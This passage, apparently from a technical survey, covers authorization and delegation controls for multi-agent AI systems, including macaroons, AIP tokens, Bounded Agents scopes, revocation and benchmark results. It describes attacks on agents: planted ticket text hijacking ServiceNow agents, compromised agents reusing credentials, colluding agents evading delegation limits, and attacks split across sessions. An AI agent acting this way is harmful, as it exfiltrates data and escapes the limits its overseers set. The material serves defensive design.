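Recent drafts submitted to the IETF address gaps in the `act` field. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a consistent way to represent agents and other actors across several kinds of token. That version appeared in April and expired on 1 November. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve, disclose and check a chain of actors over successive exchanges. That version dates from 15 June and expires on 17 December. Both drafts are individual submissions. Anyone can make such a submission, and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it. OAuth 2.1, which MCP requires authorization servers to implement, is also still a draft.

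Verifiable chains would keep a service from altering the history to hide its own part in an attack. But the drafts mainly address the record, and a fully verified chain can still end in a token that grants access to every file in a company.

Wei and Xiong report that the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has opened a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. They argue that the industry is standardising its "plumbing" before agreeing on what authority means. This seems fair for the protocols here, which specify in detail how a client obtains a token but let each server decide what its scopes mean.

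The US National Security Agency (NSA) published finished guidance on 20 May 2026. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) criticises MCP for making authorization optional and for leaving token expiry, renewal and revocation largely to implementers. It also warns that a server can change its behaviour after a user has approved it, often without triggering a new approval request. The NSA recommends sandboxing tools, filtering outgoing connections, logging every call with its parameters and the identities involved, and scanning networks for unauthorised servers. It also suggests signing individual messages and giving them expiry times.

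The guidance refers to the November 2025 version of MCP, but much of its criticism still applies. The July revision requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't store a secret securely, but authorization remains optional and short-lived access tokens are only recommended.

In one of the NSA's examples, users gave a tool server for GitHub blanket access to their repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private code and publish it in a public repository. A token limited to a single repository would have prevented this. But some tasks require reading a private repository and writing to a public one, and a token with exactly the scopes needed for such a task would still permit the leak.

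## Macaroons, tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

A service that wants to pass on only part of its access can ask an OAuth authorization server for a narrower token. According to *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, this requires a request to the server at every hop, so a chain of agents can delegate only while the server is available. A macaroon is a token that any holder can narrow by adding a condition, without contacting anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Macaroons* as an alternative to web cookies and similar tokens, which usually give unconditional access to anyone who obtains a copy.

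### How the signatures fit together

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, such as the common HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Only someone with the key k can feasibly compute HMAC(k, m) for a message m, and the result does not reveal k. The result also looks random, so it can serve as the key for another hash.

Suppose the mail service issues a token for sending messages. It chooses a random identifier n and a secret root key K, which it never gives away. The token's first signature is

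s₀ = HMAC(K, n).

The orchestrator receives n and s₀. To add a condition, it hashes the condition with the current signature as the key, and later holders do the same:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

Each holder passes on the identifier, all the conditions and the newest signature, and leaves out the older signatures.

When a request arrives, the mail service uses n to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the final value with the signature in the token. It then checks every condition against the request and refuses if it cannot confirm one of them. Let A₀ be the set of requests that the original token permits, and let Cᵢ be the set of requests that satisfy condition i. A token with k conditions permits

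A₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ.

Adding a condition can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. Harrison and colleagues' undecidability result concerned systems whose commands can add new rights. Adding a condition to a macaroon never adds rights, so A₀ is an upper limit on what anyone can derive from the token.

### A mail token in three hands

In the sales-summary example, suppose the orchestrator asks a sub-agent at 14:00 to handle delivery. Before passing on the token, the orchestrator adds a condition that the recipient must be Alice. The sub-agent adds a one-hour limit and passes the token to a third service, which formats and sends messages.

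| Service | Conditions in its token | Signature it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | none | s₀ = HMAC(K, n) |
| Sub-agent | recipient | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "recipient = alice@partner.example") |
| Formatting service | recipient, time | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time < 15:00") |

If an attacker takes over the formatting service, they can try several ways to escape the conditions:

- **Dropping the time limit.** The attacker deletes the condition and sends the rest of the token with s₂. The mail service computes s₁, finds that it differs from s₂ and refuses. The attacker needs s₁ but can't recover it from s₂.
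- **Dropping the recipient.** The matching signature would be HMAC(s₀, "time < 15:00"), and the attacker does not have s₀.
- **Adding Bob.** The attacker can add "recipient = bob@example.com" and compute a valid signature. But the mail service then requires the recipient to be both Alice and Bob, so it refuses every message.

A condition restricts only the services that receive the token after the condition is added. The orchestrator still has s₀ and can write to anyone. If the sub-agent leaks s₁ to the formatting service, that service can ignore the time limit but not the recipient condition. Anyone who wants to restrict a service they distrust therefore has to add the condition before that service receives the token.

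The cryptography itself is well founded. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defined security for such tokens and analysed several constructions. Birgisson and colleagues note that the proofs also revealed a requirement for the encryption that macaroons use in conditions involving third parties.

Miller's forwarders also narrow access, but they do it by passing every request through an intermediary. A macaroon's holder contacts the mail service directly, which avoids the extra step but means that the orchestrator cannot cut off access by disabling an intermediary.

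Macaroons also fit awkwardly with fail-safe defaults, because they start with broad authority and subtract from it. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation. Its old tokens might not restrict operations, because reading was the only one when they were issued, so they would also permit deletion. Birgisson and colleagues suggest either refusing the new operation by default or adding a condition that limits each token to one version of the service.

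### Conditions that someone else must confirm

The mail service can check the time and the recipient itself, but not whether a person has approved a message. A third-party condition requires the holder to obtain proof from another service. The proof is a second macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues call a discharge.

Suppose the mail service wants a human's approval for each message, and a separate approval service handles the requests:

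1. The mail service creates a random key r for the condition. It encrypts r and the statement "an approver has accepted this message" so that only the approval service can read them. It also encrypts r using the token's current signature.
2. It adds both encrypted pieces to the token as a condition, hashes them into the signature as usual, and gives the token to the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator sends the first piece and the draft to the approval service, which decrypts the piece and shows the draft to a person.
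4. If the person approves, the approval service creates a second macaroon with r as its root key. It can add its own conditions, such as the recipient, a hash of the approved text and an expiry ten minutes away.
5. The orchestrator hashes the two macaroons' signatures together, which ties the approval to this token, and sends both macaroons with the message.
6. The mail service recomputes the first chain, uses it to decrypt r, recomputes the second chain and checks the conditions in both.

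Step 5 guards against an impostor. If the orchestrator sent an untied approval to the wrong service by mistake, that service might use it to satisfy a matching condition in its own token.

After the person gives approval, the orchestrator might read something that persuades it to change the message. The conditions in step 4 let the mail service accept only the text and recipient that the person approved.

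Any holder can add a third-party condition, so the mail service needs no previous relationship with the approval service. In Birgisson and colleagues' main example, a discussion forum requires readers of a stored file to log in at an authentication service that the storage service has never dealt with. But an orchestrator that adds an approval condition still holds the token without it, and may also know r, which would let it forge an approval. The condition would then restrict only the sub-agents. To restrict the orchestrator as well, the mail service or the analyst has to add the condition before the orchestrator gets the token.

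### Signatures that other services can check

A service needs a macaroon's root key to verify it, and anyone with the root key can create tokens with no conditions. The original design therefore lets only the issuing service verify a token. This is fine for one mail service but inconvenient if tool servers run by several companies need to accept the same token.

Public-key signatures remove this restriction because the key that checks a signature can't create one. In the public-key variant that Birgisson and colleagues outline, each holder creates a new key pair, signs a statement that the new public key has some part of the holder's authority, and gives the new private key to the recipient. The recipient can extend the chain from its own link but not from an earlier one, because it lacks the earlier private keys.

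They preferred keyed hashes mainly for speed. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature took 458, about 160 times as long. Creating a new pair of RSA keys took 54 milliseconds. This advantage matters much less for agents. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, measured delegation from an orchestrator to a specialist, both running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The whole process took 2,749 milliseconds on average, almost all of it spent running the models. Creating, narrowing and checking a token with public-key signatures took 2.35 milliseconds.

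AIP, the Agent Identity Protocol, uses an existing token format called Biscuit to carry a signed history of each delegation. In Prakash's example, the authority shrinks as follows:

| Holder | Permitted tools | Spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | all | $5.00 |
| Research analyst | search, browse | $0.50 |
| Temporary sub-agent | search | $0.10 |

Each delegator signs a block that identifies itself and the next agent, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the delegation. The verifier evaluates all the blocks together and rejects any that would widen an earlier limit. When the temporary agent finishes, it can sign a final block with a hash of the result and the cost, here three cents. The signature makes the agent answerable for the claim but doesn't show that it is true unless the delegator or someone else checks the work and signs too.

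Prakash ran six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six: using a tool outside the scope, presenting an expired token, using the wrong key and altering the token. It did not stop an agent from delegating too many times or leaving the reason blank.

The tests show that the software enforces these rules, but the figure of 600 attempts overstates the variety of the tests, which repeated the same six violations many times. Ordinary tokens failed on the last two because they have no such rules. The requirement to give a reason is also weak, since a hijacked agent can write a false one. All the measurements came from a single machine, so they leave out the delays and failures of a real network.

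A macaroon's conditions can express time and spending limits, although Prakash writes that they can't. Birgisson and colleagues use time limits throughout and let each service choose the language for its conditions. Prakash also objects that every verifier could forge tokens, which is true when several services share a root key.

cA2A, the design that Wei and Xiong cite as a remedy for the missing limits on delegation in the Agent2Agent protocol, also combines narrowing credentials with a record of each hop. Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique wrote it as a profile, meaning a set of rules for using the existing protocol.

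*InterSAGE* (2026) describes a gap in AIP, whose chain starts from a single issuer even though an agent may pass through several organisations before anyone uses it. InterSAGE applies the narrowing rule along this supply chain as well, so it can detect when an agent's operator grants more than an earlier party allowed.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) examined four popular frameworks for building agents and found that three came with no means of confining an agent and the fourth had only partial confinement. Macaroons lack a formal standard, as Madden (2024) points out in a set of slides, although they can use OAuth's fields for scope, audience and expiry as conditions. A company that adopts macaroons therefore has to agree with every service involved on the format and on what the conditions mean.

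### Who may pass authority on

An ordinary macaroon doesn't separate the right to use a permission from the right to give it to someone else. Any holder can hand out copies, and the list of conditions doesn't record who added each one. The mail service can't determine how many services the token has passed through.

AIP can limit this because its blocks identify each delegator and recipient. The first block sets a maximum number of delegations, three by default, and a verifier rejects a longer chain. A token can also specify whether its holder may delegate at all, as in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs. In its example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 and permission to delegate parts of the job. The coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 and permission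 to search for and hold seats, but not buy them. Once the traveller accepts the whole plan, the coordinator revokes these tokens and issues new ones that permit payment.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose macaroon-based tokens of this kind as part of a broader framework that also includes rules on who may grant what. They treat delegation as a transfer of responsibility as well as authority, and they want tighter control over irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email or deleting a database, than over reversible ones, such as drafting an email. A mail system could apply this by letting a sub-agent pass on a token for drafting emails but not one for sending them.

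Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains in which each agent carries out any request that isn't clearly forbidden, so a small misunderstanding at the start spreads to the end. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or refer them to a person. This could help, but it depends on the models' judgment. Prakash notes that the token proposal had no protocol or implementation, so there are no test results to compare with AIP's.

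Cryptography can't stop an agent that may not delegate from using its own token to carry out another agent's request. The service receives a valid token from the permitted holder. A limit on delegation therefore mainly restrains honest agents and keeps the record accurate. It does little against two agents that cooperate to evade it, and Prakash states that AIP doesn't prevent such collusion.

### Whether the conditions are the right ones

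A token enforces a condition even when the condition is wrong. If planted text causes the orchestrator to address the report to Bob, the orchestrator adds Bob's address to the token as the condition, and every later service enforces it.

CAPMAS, by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, combines macaroons with a step that selects permissions based on what the task means. Zhou and Zhang point out that this kind of selection may depend on a model, and that the cryptography only keeps later services from expanding the permissions the model selected. Choosing permissions well is a separate problem that strong signatures don't help solve.

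Surapani and colleagues suggest that an orchestrator could limit a sub-agent's macaroon by task, endpoint, number of uses, time or recipient, provided the service that checks the token can interpret these limits. A condition such as "only for the quarterly summary" is useless if the mail service can't identify a quarterly summary. A hash of the approved text is much harder for people to read, but the mail service can check it exactly.

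Narrowing could have helped against the ticket attack on ServiceNow. Suppose the platform had given the summarising agent a token for reading one ticket, before the agent saw the attacker's text. The agent could then have passed on no more than that, and the Record Management agent could not have used the token to open the protected ticket or edit the attacker's ticket. But this works only if the second agent acts solely with the token it receives. If it also has the administrator's general rights, it can use those instead and become a confused deputy.

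### Stolen tokens

A basic macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief can use it for anything its conditions allow. *A2ABreak* (2026), an analysis of the Agent2Agent protocol, describes how a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can keep the credentials that pass through it and use them later, beyond the task they were issued for. Short expiry helps, and AIP recommends less than an hour, but Prakash acknowledges that AIP's token alone doesn't stop someone from replaying it before it expires.

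Binding the token to a key gives stronger protection. Birgisson and colleagues describe a condition that requires the holder to present a message signed with a particular private key. The orchestrator can add this condition, specifying the sub-agent's public key, before handing over the token. A thief can't remove the condition and, without the private key, can't satisfy it. The signature should also cover something new each time, or the thief could copy an old signed message along with the token and reuse it. In Subramanian and Sengupta's design, the service sends the agent a random string to sign.

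This protection makes honest delegation harder. A sub-agent can no longer just pass its macaroon to a formatting service, because the service lacks the sub-agent's key. The sub-agent has to sign each of the service's requests or obtain a new token from someone earlier in the chain. Public-key designs make this easier because the sub-agent can sign a statement that delegates part of its authority to the formatting service's key.

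The model also must not have access to the key. Subramanian and Sengupta put credentials in a wallet, a separate program that signs requests according to fixed policies and never shows the model a private key. They recommend that the wallet give the same reply whenever it refuses a request, so an attacker can't learn its rules by trying different requests. The wallet makes it much harder to extract a key with planted text, but a hijacked agent can still ask it to sign anything its policies allow.

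### Limits that several tokens share

Conditions on a token apply to one request at a time, and the token contains no record of what other holders have done. In AIP, for example, an orchestrator with a spending ceiling of $5.00 could give 20 sub-agents ceilings of $0.50 each. Each new token is narrower than the orchestrator's, but together they permit $10.00 of spending. Prakash says that the ceilings are not running balances, and he leaves adding up the total to the software that runs the agents.

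*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, adds the case of a request whose outcome is unknown. If a payment times out, the token can't show whether the money left the account, so a retry might spend it twice. Schrock proposes reserving the money before acting and settling the account afterwards. *Provable Authority* (2026) similarly reserves part of a total limit before issuing a credential that works once. Both designs need a shared record that is up to date before each action, which gives up some of the independence that lets a macaroon's holder delegate without contacting anyone.

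## Bounded Agents, limits that hold across a chain of calls

A shared record can hold the actions agents have taken as well as the money they have spent. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) builds a model of delegation around such a record. Software outside the agents keeps the record for one session, from when a person starts a task until the task ends, and checks it before allowing each action. This is meant to limit what a chain of agents can do together, even if an attacker controls one of them.

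### How a scope narrows

A scope S has four parts, (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources an agent may use, A is the set of action types it may perform, and D is the set of data classes it may handle, such as public or confidential. X lists pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. Two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The result keeps only what both scopes permit, and it keeps every prohibition from either. Each agent has a role scope, which describes the most its job could require. When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the delegator's current scope with the recipient's role scope. Suppose the orchestrator in the sales-summary example calls a forecasting agent:

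| Part | Orchestrator's scope | Forecasting agent's role | What the forecasting agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | sales records, draft, outbox | sales records, payroll | sales records |
| Actions | read, write, send outside | read, send outside | read, send outside |
| Data classes | public, internal | internal, confidential | internal |
| Forbidden pairs | read with delete | read with send outside | both pairs |

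The forecasting agent might read the payroll when it works for the finance director, but it can't read it for this orchestrator. The language models aren't involved in the calculation, so planted text can't change the result.

### Why checking single actions misses a theft

An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send outside mail. But if it reads a file and then mails the contents to a stranger, a check that evaluates each request separately will allow both steps, because only the combination breaks a rule.

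Muruaga's software records which types of action have occurred in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Suppose a theft requires both reading and sending outside, and that pair is in X. The software refuses whichever action comes second, because the first is already on record. This proof assumes the software decides on one action at a time. If two sub-agents submitted a read and a send at the same instant, each check could miss the other action.

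A thief can also steal data in stages, for example by reading a file, copying its contents elsewhere and sending the copy through an internal channel. Bans on pairs of actions may not catch this, so the model also allows bans on longer sequences, which apply even when other actions come in between.

These bans are coarse. An agent that mails a public brochure to a supplier can't read a file afterwards if that pair of actions is forbidden, even though nothing confidential has left. The software checks only the types of action. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't track which data went into which message.

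A bigger problem is that some tasks need the forbidden pair of actions. The sales summary, for example, requires reading records and sending a message to a partner firm. Muruaga has whoever starts the session declare its intent, which lists the resources and actions the task needs. If the intent explicitly includes both actions, the software lifts the ban on that pair for the session. The ban then no longer stops a theft that uses the same two actions as the legitimate task, so the mail service has to prevent the leak by checking for the approved text and recipient. Bans on longer sequences stay in force whatever the intent includes.

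### Budgets and the limit on damage

Delegation also passes down a budget with ceilings on the number of delegations, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. The software fixes these ceilings at the start of the session, and a delegate's ceilings can't exceed its delegator's.

For the blast radius, each resource r gets a score from 0 to 1 based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard damage would be to reverse, and how sensitive its data is. Muruaga's illustrative scores include 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database. Let Rᵢ be the resources in agent i's scope, βᵢ its ceiling and uᵢ the amount already used. The agent can still reach

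BRᵢ = Rᵢ ∩ {r : score(r) ≤ βᵢ − uᵢ}.

The set BRᵢ cannot grow at any hop. Intersection gives Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₋₁, and the ceiling rule gives βᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁. A delegate also inherits its delegator's usage, so uᵢ ≥ uᵢ₋₁. Therefore βᵢ − uᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₋₁, and any resource within the delegate's remaining budget was also within the delegator's. Hence BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁.

By default, each ceiling is 0.7 times the one above it. Suppose an orchestrator has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.14 on a calendar entry. With 0.86 left, it can reach a customer record but not the production database. The 0.14 also counts against the agents below it. Its sub-agent therefore has 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56, enough for a team document but not a customer record. The next agent has 0.49 − 0.14 = 0.35, which is too little for either the team document or the customer record.

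The theorem guarantees only that delegation does not enlarge the reachable set. The set may stay the same size through the whole chain, and the first agent may start with far too much access, so a designer still has to choose sensible scopes.

### The ServiceNow ticket under this rule

In the attack on ServiceNow's agents, a summarising agent followed text planted in a help-desk ticket and recruited the Record Management agent, which copied a protected ticket into one the attacker could open. Under Muruaga's rule, the chain runs from the administrator to the summarising agent and then to the Record Management agent. If the summarising agent's role is read-only, the permitted actions are

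{read, create, update} ∩ {read} ∩ {read, create, update} = {read}.

The Record Management agent can read the protected ticket, but the software blocks it from changing the attacker's ticket. The copy fails even though the administrator and the Record Management agent could each make that change in other work.

This depends on the summarising agent never needing to write. If it had to save its summaries, the intersection would still include "update", and the designer would have to restrict which tickets the agent could change.

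The software must also record the right delegator in the chain, which is the component whose output caused a call, even if a different component placed it. If the record showed ServiceNow's Orchestrator delegating to each agent separately, the Record Management agent would inherit the Orchestrator's wider scope and the copy would succeed.

### Results with the attack call inserted

Muruaga evaluated the model on 3,154 instances from six sets of tests.

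| Tests | Instances | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 2 to 8 delegations | 99 | All decisions as expected |
| InjecAgent benchmark | 1,054 | 0 of 544 data thefts succeeded; 60.4% of 510 direct-harm attacks did |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | 0 of 200 disruptive attacks succeeded; 60 of 200 stealthy ones did |
| AgentDojo, effect on users' tasks | 949 | 8.6 or 13.9 points fewer tasks completed |
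| AgentDojo, inserted attacks | 609 | No data theft succeeded; 18 other attacks did |
| Muruaga's own attacks and controls | 43 | 23 of 24 attack variants blocked |

The two AgentDojo sets overlap, so the total overstates the number of separate cases.

The inserted attacks are the most informative because they test the system's ability to stop a harmful call separately from the model's resistance to planted text. The result of an ordinary AgentDojo run depends on both. Muruaga removed the model's resistance by inserting the benchmark's own attack call after the agent's first legitimate call, as though a hijacked model had made it.

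| Attack | Success without defence | Success with Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without a defence because the call ran before its preconditions were met, for instance before the agent had fetched the data to steal.

Forbidden combinations stopped most of the thefts, while the declared intent was the main defense against destruction and manipulation. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used a type of action that the user's task also needed, mostly creating calendar events. The other four were able to delete files because the forbidden combinations did not include reading and deleting.

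The zero success rate for data theft follows largely from the design. If the list contains the right pair and the software classifies both tools correctly, the call can't pass. This result is better evidence that the software works than that a company would write a complete list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from 0 to 39.9 per cent. On Agent Security Bench, two tools for exporting data got through because the classifier had labelled them as writing tools. Muruaga also corrected faulty configurations before the final runs, an opportunity that a company facing a new attack may not get.

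The high rate for direct harm on InjecAgent has another cause. Those attacks need only one action, of a type that is within scope. A payment to a thief is the same type of action as a payment to a supplier, so stopping the theft requires checking the recipient.

Muruaga measured the burden on users with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the strict setting, the software refused every action that needed human approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved actions that were blocked only because they lacked approval.

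| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Weighted by the number of cases, the losses were 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. On workspace tasks, the assistant's failure rate rose from about one in 26 to about one in eight, even with a cooperative approver. Many companies would find that failure rate hard to accept for routine office work.

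The delay was negligible. A decision took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 at the 99th percentile on an idle laptop, not counting network traffic or the model's running time.

### What the guarantees assume

Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the identity provider, the software that makes and enforces decisions, the approval service or the log. The basic threat is one compromised principal in the chain. If several are compromised, scopes still narrow and bans within a session still hold, but the agents can split an attack across sessions, with one reading a file today and another sending it tomorrow.

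Splitting an attack between sessions was also the only variant that succeeded in Muruaga's own tests. The record restarts with each session, so the software never connects the two parts of the attack. Budgets have the same weakness. Wei and Xiong point out that someone who splits a goal into n tasks, each with a budget of B, can spend nB unless the system also enforces a running total for that person.

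### Two agents and one permitted purchase

Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the job to two purchasing agents, allowing each to buy one. Each obeys its own limit, but together they buy two items. Muruaga's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares each agent with its delegator and not with the delegator's other delegates.

Giving both agents access to one record isn't enough if checking and updating are separate steps:

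| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Items left on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks and finds one left | – | 1 |
| 2 | – | checks and finds one left | 1 |
| 3 | buys and updates the record | – | 0 |
| 4 | – | buys and updates the record | −1 |

The remedy is to reserve the item before buying it, with the check and the reservation as one indivisible step:

```
reserve(id, amount):
    in one indivisible step:
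        if id is already on record:
            return its status
        if spent + reserved + amount > limit:
            refuse
        reserved = reserved + amount
        record id as reserved
```

Agent A's reservation now leaves nothing for agent B. When the purchase goes through, the software moves the amount from "reserved" to "spent". The sum of the two never exceeds the limit, however many agents share it. Muruaga requires the software to update budgets in one step before each action. Wei and Xiong still list the lack of indivisible handling of shared limits as the gap in Bounded Agents, probably because its proofs follow a single chain.

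An alternative is to divide the limit in advance. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that the budgets of an agent's delegates add up to no more than the agent has left. The delegates can then work without consulting a shared record before every purchase, but one can run short while another has money left. If two delegates get $50 each and one needs $60, the system refuses the purchase even if the other has spent nothing.

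Retries after a timeout complicate both arrangements. If agent A repeats its order with the same identifier, a shop that detects duplicates will not fulfil it twice. But Zhou and Zhang note that a language model may respond to a timeout by rewording the order, splitting it or switching to another tool, so the new request no longer matches the old one. A shared limit can still prevent the second purchase, as long as the software keeps the original reservation.

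Wei and Xiong therefore count a request with an unknown outcome as spent until the service confirms what happened. This is safe, but an order that never reached the shop can block the budget until somebody resolves it. Revoking the agent's permission prevents a retry but doesn't show whether the original request went through, and the shop may already have shipped the item.

### Withdrawing authority from shared services

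Revocation is simple when every agent has one delegator, because the system can cut off an agent and every agent below it. *InterSAGE* does this. But when several agents share a specialist, revoking one of them also cuts off the specialist for the others.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a graph G. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. Let reach(G) be the set of agents with such a path. If somebody withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

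T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G − e).

Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to a specialist, which delegates to a helper. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, the specialist and the helper should keep running because the path through billing remains, so T(e) is empty. Cutting off everyone below the withdrawn link would wrongly stop both. The opposite error can occur when a chain crosses between companies. If the specialist has only one delegator and the helper runs at another company, a revocation that covers only the first company's register leaves the helper active when it should stop.

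When several delegations are withdrawn at once, their effects must be calculated together. Withdrawing only the scheduling delegation or only the billing delegation cuts off nobody. Withdrawing both removes both of the specialist's sources of authority, but a system that calculated the two results separately and merged them would still cut off nobody.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one delegator. In 320 cases, cutting off everything below a link would have stopped an agent that still had a valid path, and their method kept the agent running in all of them. The sample is too small to show how common shared agents are in companies, but it shows that ordinary frameworks produce them.

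A surviving path also creates a risk that the specialist will finish the scheduling agent's work under the billing agent's authority. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) allow work to continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another current source of authority that is sufficient on its own. This requires a record of who granted what to whom. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before its manager loses a grant. Whether the export may proceed depends on whether an independent grant survives, and this can differ between two systems even if the same agents can currently reach one another in both.

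### Delegates that outlive their supervisors

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it has started. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a controller gets confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revokes the task's token and sees its process end. But a queue has already accepted a message from the task, so a remote worker can still use that message to complete a transaction.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop functions of six agent frameworks with small programs that didn't use a language model. Tools running in separate threads could finish their work after the framework had reported a cancellation. Some actions also took effect after a timeout. When LangGraph resumed a paused run, it repeated actions from before the pause. One framework didn't allow a timeout on a tool it couldn't stop, which is less convenient but avoids giving users a false guarantee.

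Both papers move the final check to where the effect occurs. Khan puts a gate outside the framework and sends every action through it, which adds about one millisecond per write. Zhu and Wang retire the current version of a grant and have each service refuse later work that relies on it. In their tests, an already scheduled action still went through after the task was cancelled, and also after the grant was retired without a check at the service. Adding the check stopped it. If a service can't report its pending work, their system returns "indeterminate" rather than treating silence as a successful shutdown.

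Expiry limits the damage when nobody revokes a grant. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) rules out permanent grants and prevents a delegate from extending the time it was given. A controller renews the grant at intervals during a long job. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a stricter version in which the delegate's credential depends on regular proof that its parent is still running, much like Miller's dead man's switch. With a five-minute grant, a delegate whose parent has stopped keeps its authority for at most five minutes after the last renewal. However, an eight-hour job then needs 96 grants, and if the supervisor loses its connection for five minutes, legitimate work stops too.

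### Services that can do what their callers cannot

Several designs limit a request to the permissions shared by every party in the chain, including the user. In a demonstration by Red Hat, a software company, a user named Bob can open three of five documents because he has access to the finance and administration departments. When he delegates to a summarising agent with access to finance and engineering, the agent can open only two for him, because finance is the only department they share. A request made without a user gets no access.

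*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats the user's authorization as necessary but not sufficient for access further down the chain. Surapani and colleagues describe attenuation at each hop as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a consensus. That caution is sensible because people often call a service to do something they can't do themselves.

The sales-summary system already contains such a service. Strict intersection of the orchestrator's and the mail service's permissions on the outbox gives

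{add} ∩ {read, transmit} = ∅,

so the mail service could send nothing for the orchestrator. Giving the orchestrator permission to transmit would fix the calculation and ruin the design, because the orchestrator could then send mail without the approval check. Hardy's compiler would have had the same trouble. Its users had no right to write to the statistics file, so it could not have recorded statistics while working for them.

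Intersection prevents a deputy from using authority that its caller lacks, and Tallam argues that it rules out the confused deputy. But it would not have prevented the ServiceNow attack, because the administrator who started the chain had every permission that the agents used. Only a narrow role for the summarising agent would have stopped the copy.

Bounded Agents avoids part of the conflict by treating tools differently from agents. An agent needs "send outside" in its scope to call a mail tool, while the service behind the tool keeps its own permissions and checks. This works less well when the service is an agent with wide authority. *EAIR* (2026) tests such a case. An employee's assistant can search only a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent that can read full personnel, finance or security records. In the vulnerable version, the request doesn't include the requester's identity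 and permissions. Under strict intersection, the specialist would lose the access that makes it useful. If it uses its own authority freely, it may return private details to someone entitled only to public ones.

One solution is to record what a caller may cause other services to do, as well as what it may do directly. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the example of a customer who can't operate the banking system but may have a payment gateway move their money. Confusion arises when the request picks a target and the gateway acts on it in a way the customer had no right to cause. By this test, Hardy's compiler may write to its statistics file on its own behalf, but not because a user named that file as the destination for debugging output. The distinction is clear in a compiler but harder to apply when a language model chooses targets from a mixture of instructions, documents and earlier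 messages.

Java offers a mechanism for separating the two kinds of authority in code. According to OpenJDK's documentation, a permission check normally goes back through the chain of callers, but a privileged call can end the search early. Mullan (2011), in *JEP 140*, proposed letting code assert only a chosen subset of its own privileges, while Java still checks all other permissions against the callers. A personnel service could then use its own authority to read a record but still need the caller's authority to send the contents anywhere. The code must decide when to assert the service's privileges, because planted text could influence the decision if the model made it.

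*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a service that needs more access than its caller can delegate to get a new grant from an independent authority. For example, the head of personnel could let the forecasting agent read payroll totals for one report. The record then shows where the right came from, instead of implying that the orchestrator passed on a right it never had. But someone with the authority and time has to decide, which may be too slow for a service that handles thousands of requests an hour.

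For the personnel specialist, filtering the answer may be enough. The service reads the whole record under its own authority, and ordinary code returns only the fields that the original requester may see. The call has to include the original requester's identity, and the code has to filter the fields before a model turns them into prose.

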